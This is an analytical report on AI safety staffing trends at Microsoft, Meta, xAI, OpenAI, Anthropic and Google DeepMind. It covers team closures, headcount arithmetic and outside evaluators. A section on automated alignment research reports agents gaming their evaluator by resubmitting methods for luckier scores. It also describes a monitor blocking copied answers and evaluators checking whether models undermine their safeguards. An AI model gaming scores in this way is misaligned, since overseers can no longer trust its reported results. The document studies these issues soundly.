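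In a meeting recording obtained by Platformer, Microsoft vice president John Montgomery attributed the October changes to strong pressure from the chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He said much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the company. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined but said the team was "evolving" and not going away. Microsoft had eliminated the team within five months of the changes.

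Microsoft wrote in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that it had moved some of the team into user research and design groups. It had also put more resources into the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft confirmed that closing what remained of the team affected seven people.

#### Did the number of people fall?

The team shrank from 30 people to none, but most of its members stayed at Microsoft. The company said in spring 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, and that the number had grown since 2017. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted over 400 by the end of 2023, an increase of 16.6% in six months, which implies about 408.

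More than half of the 400 worked on responsible AI full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). So the number of full-time staff rose from 129 to more than 200 within the year. That gain of at least 71 exceeded the whole group's growth of about 58, so the number of part-timers fell. Some of them had presumably switched to full-time work.

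Bloomberg Law also noted that the additions included existing employees as well as new hires, so some of the growth may have come from reclassifying staff. Microsoft had more than 140 "champions", who help colleagues apply its AI rules, and over 50 of them had joined the programme in 2023. If Microsoft included them in the 400, they could account for much of the growth.

The layoff itself hardly changed the share of Microsoft's staff who worked on responsible AI. If the seven were the only responsible AI staff among the 10,000 people Microsoft dismissed, they made up 0.07% of the layoffs. Responsible AI staff were about 0.16% of the company's roughly 220,000 employees, or 0.06% counting only those who did it full time. On that assumption, the layoff raised the share very slightly on the larger count and lowered it by even less on the full-time count.

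#### Did the work continue?

Microsoft's ethics and society team mainly helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. A former employee told Platformer that designers read the principles but didn't know how to use them, so the team showed them how, and made rules where there were none. The team also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. Microsoft argued that specialists inside the product groups could do this work better than a central team. One employee thought the closure left a gap in the design of AI products as a whole, which specialists working on separate products might well miss.

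#### Did anyone take over the authority?

The team had little authority. In 2022 it tested Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written descriptions, and found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists, among other measures. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without adopting these measures, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

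The power to set rules belonged to a different group, the Office of Responsible AI, which survived. A council chaired jointly by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sits above that office. Scott was one of the two executives Montgomery had described as pressing for speed, so Microsoft had the same overlap between shipping models and overseeing them that critics later saw at OpenAI.

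The closure therefore did cut one kind of work, even though the company's overall count was rising. The numbers support both the loss that Meyer (2023) emphasised in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* and the growth that Microsoft emphasised.

### What Microsoft's 400 people amount to

The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated what share of Microsoft's AI staff the 400 represented. It counted them as about 300 full-time positions and divided by 7,133, an outside estimate of the company's AI employees in March 2023, to get about 4%. The Center called this a maximum because Microsoft had probably hired more AI staff since then.

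Figures from the same season avoid that problem. In spring 2023 the 129 full-time staff were 1.8% of 7,133. If the other 221 or so each spent half their time on responsible AI, the total was equivalent to about 240 full-time staff, or 3.4%; if they each spent one day a week on it, about 173, or 2.4%.

None of these figures is a safety share in the sense used for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Microsoft's principles for responsible AI cover fairness, privacy and inclusiveness as well as safety, and the 350 people working on responsible AI included some in sales. Microsoft's closest equivalent to core safety staff is probably its AI Red Team, which attacks models to find their weak points. The team's size is not public.

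There is also no later total to show whether the growth lasted. The governance sections of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describe reporting lines but give no headcount. The reports do give some measures of output. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 AI products and features before release, along with more than 450 uses it considered sensitive.

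These figures are good evidence that the work continued, but poor evidence of how many people did it. Microsoft also built software that sorts products by risk and automates some of the testing, which can let the same team complete more reviews. A team can also complete more by spending less time on each one.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

Before Meta broke up its responsible AI team, it had already moved the staff once. In June 2022 it gave control of much of its AI work to its product groups, and the Responsible AI organisation joined a team called Social Impact. Meta (2022) said that having a central AI organisation had given it leverage in some areas but made it hard to work closely with products. In September 2022 Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which had considered the possible harms of its products. A Meta vice president had been promoting that team only a year earlier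 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*).

The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members went to the generative AI group, which builds products such as chatbots, and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the company would keep investing in safe AI development and the members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*.

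The test gives a less favourable result for Meta than for Microsoft. The reports describe transfers rather than dismissals, so the number of people at Meta who could do the work probably didn't fall immediately. But Verdict described the move as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. If that was the purpose, some of the transferred staff were presumably meant to spend their time building products. Carvill's assurance that they would "support" responsible AI could be true even if they spent very little time on it.

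The larger doubt is whether anyone at Meta still had the authority to object to a product. Carvill promised investment and support but didn't identify anyone who did. Microsoft, by contrast, still had a central office writing the rules after it closed its team. The change in Meta's safety share also can't be calculated without knowing the size of Meta's team.

In further cuts described by press reports in October 2025, Meta laid off about 600 people from its AI division. It also laid off some of the staff who reviewed new products for privacy and other risks, after automating part of their work. Much of the reviewers' work concerned privacy law, so many of them would not count as safety staff, even under a broad definition. It is not public how many of the 600 worked on AI safety, or how big Meta's safety teams are now.

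### xAI: a large developer with almost no safety staff

Elon Musk's xAI never built a sizeable safety team. The Verge reported that when xAI released its chatbot Grok in 2023, it was unclear whether the company had any safety team.

The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the company, that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The team worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of staff, according to the Post. Its figure for xAI is unusually well supported, since xAI itself reported a similar number, four, to the Future of Life Institute that July.

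In 2025 xAI therefore had about as many safety staff as DeepMind had in 2016, but it also had a chatbot used by the public. Three people would be 1% of a company of 300, 0.3% of a company of 1,000 and 0.1% of a company of 3,000. In early 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, and xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares, according to The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. The merger makes safety's share of staff harder to calculate, because SpaceX's headcount includes people who build rockets.

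A broad count that included staff who enforce the rules on X, Musk's social network, where many people use Grok, would be somewhat higher. But Musk had cut those teams too. Australia's online safety regulator found that after he bought the network in 2022, it lost 30% of its trust and safety staff worldwide and 80% of its safety engineers, as The Verge noted.

#### Departures and former employees' accounts

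Around the end of 2025, Grok began producing sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. The Intelligibberish blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* says that three people with safety roles had left xAI in the preceding weeks: the head of product safety and the people in charge of safety in the later stages of training and of Grok's personality and behaviour. None gave a reason. The blog is a weak source, especially for the timing. If it is right, and all three were among the four people xAI had counted in July, only one of the four remained until the company found replacements.

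Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. By then, half of the 12 founders had left. Musk described some of the departures as part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". A former employee told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The former employee also said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. If "zero" refers to the number of safety staff, it conflicts with xAI's own answer from 2025, though it may have been accurate after the departures. The speaker may instead have meant that the safety staff had no influence.

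Other evidence also suggests that the safety teams' lack of influence was a bigger problem than their size. The Post reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. Hiring more safety staff would not have helped much if managers had ignored them too.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes a similar complaint in a lawsuit he filed in June 2026. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). In October 2026 he told the New York City Council he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss had replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported the testimony and that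 a SpaceX representative at the hearing said she did not know about the incident.

Kim's account is one side of a lawsuit, and he now heads an AI safety think tank, so he has reasons to tell it strongly. It also shows a limit of measuring safety by headcount. Kim built systems for training Grok, so he would probably not have counted as safety staff, and his dismissal would have raised safety's share of xAI's staff very slightly.

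#### Later hiring

The Independent reported that, after the image scandal, xAI said it would stop users from making sexualised images of real people where that was illegal, and that it was trying to hire more safety experts. How many it hired is not public. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the new model, released in September 2026, included safety upgrades, so at least some staff were working on safety.

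### How a new developer changes the combined share

A company like xAI can lower safety's share of the whole industry's workforce without any other company changing. Suppose the existing labs together have 10,000 employees, of whom 400 work on safety. If a new lab hires 2,000 people from outside the industry and only three of them work on safety, safety's share falls from 4% to about 3.4%.

| | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
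| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing labs | 400 | 10,000 | 4.0% |
| New lab | 3 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| All labs together | 403 | 12,000 | 3.4% |

Nobody has left a safety job and there are three more safety staff, but safety's share of the labs' combined staff has fallen by about a sixth. The new lab would have needed 80 safety staff to keep the share at 4%. If it refused to hire them, the existing labs would have to add about 80 themselves to restore that share.

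Now suppose the new lab recruits 500 of its 2,000 people from the existing labs, and none of those 500 worked on safety. The existing labs then have 400 safety staff among 9,500 employees, so their share rises to 4.2%. The combined share still falls, to 403 of 11,500, or 3.5%.

A newcomer can manage with somewhat fewer safety staff because it can copy published methods, including those for training models to refuse dangerous requests, so 80 isn't necessarily the right number. But someone has to adapt the methods to the new model, test whether they work and persuade managers to use them, and three people can't do much of that for a product with millions of users. The harm a model does also depends on the lab that released it, not on the industry average. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* similarly argues that Olson's combined count for four labs makes the companies with the fewest safety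 staff look better staffed than they are.

The choice of companies can therefore produce a trend by itself. A comparison that starts with DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016 and ends with a group that includes xAI mixes changes inside the labs with the effect of adding xAI. Following the same companies throughout avoids this but leaves out newcomers, whose models people also use.

The definition of safety staff matters just as much when the added company is Microsoft. Adding its 7,133 AI employees from 2023 to the 10,000 in the example raises the combined share from 4% to 4.4% if all 350 of its responsible AI staff count, but lowers it to 3.1% if only the 129 full-time staff count.

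## Does the evidence show that safety's share fell?

Since early 2023, safety's share of staff has very probably fallen at Anthropic and probably fallen at OpenAI. At Google DeepMind it seems to have held steady until August 2024, and what happened afterwards is unclear. But safety's share was already tiny in 2016, and no count shows that it is smaller now.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a fall has five premises:

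1. Safety's early share of staff was higher than today's.
2. Total staff grew by a known factor.
3. Safety staff grew by a smaller factor.
4. The early and late counts use the same definition of safety staff.
5. Reorganisations did not move safety work to people whom the later count leaves out.

Premise 1 nearly restates the conclusion, and proving it directly requires a safety count from both dates. Premises 2 and 3 lead to the same conclusion without those counts, because safety's share falls whenever the total grows by a larger factor than safety does. Both arguments fail if premise 4 or 5 is false, because the two counts would then measure different things.

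The table grades each premise for the period from early 2023 to the latest available figures.

| Premise | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Higher early share | Probable: true if 17 or more of 375 staff worked on safety in 2023, against about 200 of 4,500 in 2026 | No support up to August 2024 (0.7% to 1.1% at both dates); slightly more likely than not since | Very probable: true if somewhere between 6 and 17 of 85 staff worked on safety in 2023 |
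| 2. Known growth in total staff | Strong: 12-fold | Fair up to 2025 (2.2-fold); sources conflict for 2026 | Strong: 62-fold |
| 3. Slower growth in safety staff | Probable, but no count from 2023 | No support: both grew about 1.8-fold up to August 2024 | Very probable, but no company count from either date |
| 4. Same definition | Weak: one broad count, from 2026 | Good: the same team throughout | Weak: outside estimates only |
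| 5. No work moved out of the count | Doubtful: several closures and transfers | Doubtful: many other Google teams now help | Fair: no known closure or merger |

OpenAI and Anthropic have good figures for total staff but poor counts of how many work on safety. Google DeepMind's safety team has reported its own growth, but estimates of the whole unit's size in 2026 differ by almost a factor of two.

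The evidence is strongest for premise 2. The Information's organisation chart put OpenAI's headcount at more than 3,000 in November 2025, which is consistent with steady growth towards 4,500.

The best evidence for a fall covers only eight months of 2024. According to figures Daniel Kokotajlo gave Goldman, the share of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of future AI fell from about 3.3% to 1.0% in that time. Kokotajlo counted the same group both times, so the definition stayed the same. Premise 5 is doubtful even here, because some former members of the Superalignment team continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

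### Olson's count of four companies

The most widely cited figure for safety's share comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026. Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight" and called her figures a rough estimate. According to Mentat, a site that summarised the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat adds that she did not disclose her method or define a safety role.

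Mentat also puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had 30 to 50 people in 2024, which would leave 120 to 140 for Anthropic. But Mentat may have taken the 200 from Zico Kolter's court testimony, which came two months after the column, so this breakdown is only a guess.

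Olson's total for all staff looks low. Her February column, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 2,000 and OpenAI's at double that. If she used those figures again in March, her total leaves only about 5,000 employees for Google DeepMind and xAI combined. The Information had reported 5,600 at Google DeepMind alone a year earlier. Revelio Labs' estimate of 4,013 for Google DeepMind would fit within the 5,000, but it probably misses many people.

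A larger total is easy to defend. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had 4,500 employees, and a blog put Google DeepMind at perhaps 7,600 and Anthropic at 2,500 or more. Adding a guess of 1,000 for xAI brings the total for the four companies to 15,600, and 373 people would be 2.4% of that.

The next table shows how many more people Olson would have had to count as safety staff to reach a higher share.

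| Share | Extra safety staff needed if the total is 11,000 | Extra safety staff needed if the total is 15,600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 67 | 251 |
| 5% | 177 | 407 |
| 10% | 727 | 1,187 |

If Olson overlooked one safety team, the share of her total could rise to 4%, and a generous count of safeguards staff might raise it to 5%. Reaching 10% would take nearly three times as many safety staff as she found. Counting all of Anthropic's researchers, who probably numbered about 600 at the time, would bring the share most of the way to 10%, but hardly anyone would call them all safety staff. The share at these companies was therefore very likely below 10% in early 2026, whatever Olson's exact method.

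Olson's count covers only one date, so it can't show whether safety's share changed. At the end of 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI together had between 3.5 and 5.5 safety researchers among 390 to 460 employees, or 0.8% to 1.4%. Olson's 3.4% is higher, but the comparison isn't fair, because the 2016 figures cover only core safety staff and hers may not, and two of her four companies didn't exist in 2016. Showing a decline to 3.4% would require a higher earlier figure for the same four companies, and none exists.

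### How fast the whole field grew

Growth in the wider field gives a rough idea of how quickly developers could have added safety staff. By one outside estimate, about 300 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The number working on policy and other non-technical safety work rose from about 100 to 500. These figures probably miss many people at universities and companies that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

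While the technical safety field doubled, OpenAI's staff grew about eightfold and Anthropic's more than twentyfold. The two companies' safety teams could have grown faster than the field, because the companies pay well and recruit from other organizations. But to keep a constant share of staff, OpenAI's core safety team would also have had to grow about eightfold, and Anthropic's more than twentyfold.

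The same estimate puts the number of technical safety researchers in 2025 at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Its compiler guessed these numbers largely from websites, and the OpenAI figure looks low compared with Kolter's 200, even allowing for his broader definition. If the figure of 40 is roughly right, core safety staff were about 2% of Anthropic's employees at the time. Their share was higher in early 2023 if at least two of the company's 85 employees then worked on core safety.

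The evidence from publications is mixed. In an automated count of titles on the companies' research pages up to 2025, safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The count included only 59 posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic, and it left out a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. The decline measured at Anthropic may therefore be partly an error. Safety's share of OpenAI's staff could have fallen even as its share of publications rose, since a company can hire salespeople without publishing less about safety.

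### Safety jobs have widened

A company could object that safety now includes jobs that barely existed a few years ago, such as building safeguards and catching people who use a model for fraud. A count of alignment researchers does not include these jobs.

The broad definition may reverse the result for Google DeepMind, where safety's share of staff by that definition has more likely risen than fallen since 2016. DeepMind had no chatbot that needed safety staff in 2016, so its broad safety share was probably close to its core share of about 1%. It now has 7,600 people and needs 84 broad safety staff to exceed 1.1%. Its AGI safety team could account for 30 to 50 of them, and Gemini Safety and the responsible-AI staff who came from Google Research could easily account for the rest.

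The objection is weaker for OpenAI, because Kolter's count of 200 already includes people who write policy and investigate misuse. It isn't strong for Anthropic either. Even if only ten of Anthropic's 85 employees did broad safety work in early 2023, the company would need more than 620 such staff today to match that share. Anthropic may have hired many people to build safeguards, but 620 is over three times the number of safety staff Kolter counted at OpenAI.

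Abuse prevention also grows with the number of customers. A company with ten times as many users may need many more investigators to catch the same proportion of fraud. Hiring them is useful, but it doesn't show that the company has become more cautious about the models it builds.

### Merged staff disappear from the count

Safety work can also continue in teams that aren't counted as safety teams. OpenAI's July 2026 merger can't have lowered Kolter's figure, because he gave it in May.

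Safety's share at OpenAI might only appear to have fallen because alignment work on its existing models passed to other teams after ChatGPT's release. Jan Leike thought that project involved more than 100 people. If Kolter's figure of 200 left out 100 people doing such work, safety's share in 2026 was 6.7% instead of 4.4%. OpenAI would then have needed at least 25 safety staff in early 2023, rather than 17, for the share to have fallen since, and it could well have had fewer. This is the main reason to call a fall at OpenAI only probable.

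Google DeepMind has a similar problem on a larger scale. If 500 engineers elsewhere in Google each spent a tenth of their time installing safeguards for Gemini, they would add the equivalent of 50 full-time staff, about as many as the whole AGI safety team had in 2024. Many of those engineers work outside Google DeepMind, so counting them in its safety staff but not in its total staff would exaggerate safety's share.

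### AI agents do safety research

A headcount also misses work that AI agents do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how useful such agents already are. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way to train the problem out of a small model, ran the training for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their scores and used them to plan further attempts for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data.

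The top-scoring methods improved the models' behaviour on all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same problems. The humans covered seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

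The comparison favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while each human had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, and the humans received $150. At $4 an hour, a safety team could run 100 agents day and night for a year for $3.5 million, not counting the chips for their experiments. OpenAI's UK staff cost nearly that much per person in 2025.

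In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model reached 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Results like these are a good reason not to treat safety's share of staff as its share of the work. But safety's share of the work may not have risen, because the people who make models more capable use agents too. If agents multiplied everyone's output by five, the shares wouldn't change. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, partly because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days, so an agent couldn't test hundreds of fixes for it in a weekend.

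Their results also apply only to problems that people already know how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even honest agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with an error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues had clear scores to check against and still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Human safety researchers are probably most valuable on tasks without such scores, and their number still matters for those tasks.

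Outsiders can't yet measure how much research agents do at these companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Calculating safety's share of the agents' work would also require knowing what they were working on.

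### Outside evaluators

Developers have recently begun to let outside safety researchers work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees to internal systems, staff and documents. These evaluators can study risks that a test of the finished model would miss, such as those from AI agents working inside the company.

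These evaluators do safety work without being on the developer's payroll, but there are few of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving such access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team at six people, equivalent to about 0.1% of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

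OpenAI chose four organisations to send evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months there, equivalent to two full-time staff over a year, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, starting in December 2026. If each of the four organisations sent six people, the 24 evaluators would raise Kolter's count from 200 to 224, and safety's share of the 4,500 employees from 4.4% to 5.0%. The increase would last only while all 24 were there.

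Adding them to the safety staff would be misleading anyway, because most of them evaluate the company's safety work and don't replace the people who do it. Goodfire is an exception, since its interpretability researchers will mainly help OpenAI's own staff find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work. A broad count of safety staff should include contractors who do a safety researcher's job, as long as the total it is compared with also includes contractors.

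An evaluator's usefulness depends more on access than on numbers. In September, Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Its agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the full report. Safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of the promise. Still, Transluce is in a better position to criticise OpenAI than an employee would be, because it takes no payment from the company and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

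### Commercial growth or a change of priorities?

Safety's share can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it, if a company hires salespeople and engineers to serve new customers faster than it expands its safety team. Alternatively, the company's leaders may decide to give safety less so that other research can move faster. Headcounts alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

Commercial hiring can lower safety's share of all staff, but it doesn't change safety's share of research staff or shrink the safety team. It is therefore a poor explanation if the team gets smaller, becomes a smaller share of research staff, or can't get the chips and positions it asks for.

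At OpenAI, safety's share seems to have fallen both because other parts of the company grew and because safety teams lost staff or lacked resources. Sales roles took up a growing part of its job listings, and most of the growth in total staff came from outside research. But that growth can't explain why the safety group working on future AI fell from about 30 people to 16 in 2024, or why the Superalignment team, according to Fortune (2024), never received the resources OpenAI had promised.

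OpenAI's chip shortage was probably due in part to commercial growth, because ChatGPT's users needed chips. But whatever caused the shortage, OpenAI chose to serve other needs first, despite its public promise to the safety team.

OpenAI's broad safety staff roughly doubled between late 2024 and May 2026, so the later figures don't support the stronger claim that the company gave up on safety. The most likely explanation is that commercial growth caused most of the fall in the broad share, while the company's leaders also moved effort from long-term research to the safety of current products.

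Anthropic fits the commercial explanation better. The same founders have run it throughout, it is not known to have closed a safety team, and its sales hiring rose sharply. The main evidence against this explanation comes from its prospectus, from which Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would give evaluators access but would not slow the development of frontier models unless the whole industry did. This shows a limit to what the company will give up for safety, but not that the limit has changed since 2023. At Google DeepMind there is little decline to explain, at least up to August 2024.

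There may also have been too few people to hire. For core safety staff to make up 5% of their workforces in 2026, OpenAI would need 225, Anthropic 265 and Google DeepMind 380. The total of 870 exceeds the estimated 600 people who worked on technical AI safety worldwide a year earlier. The companies could have trained newcomers, as Anthropic's fellowship programme does to some extent, but all three probably could not have kept their shares at 5% at the same time.

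A shortage of candidates would leave approved posts unfilled, whereas after a change of priorities safety managers would not get permission to hire. Google DeepMind's safety team said in early 2025 that it was short of people and had enough compute, which suggests a shortage of candidates or of approved posts. The Superalignment team was short of compute, which more applicants would not have fixed. The most useful evidence for the years since then would be the number of posts and the amount of compute that each safety team requested and received.
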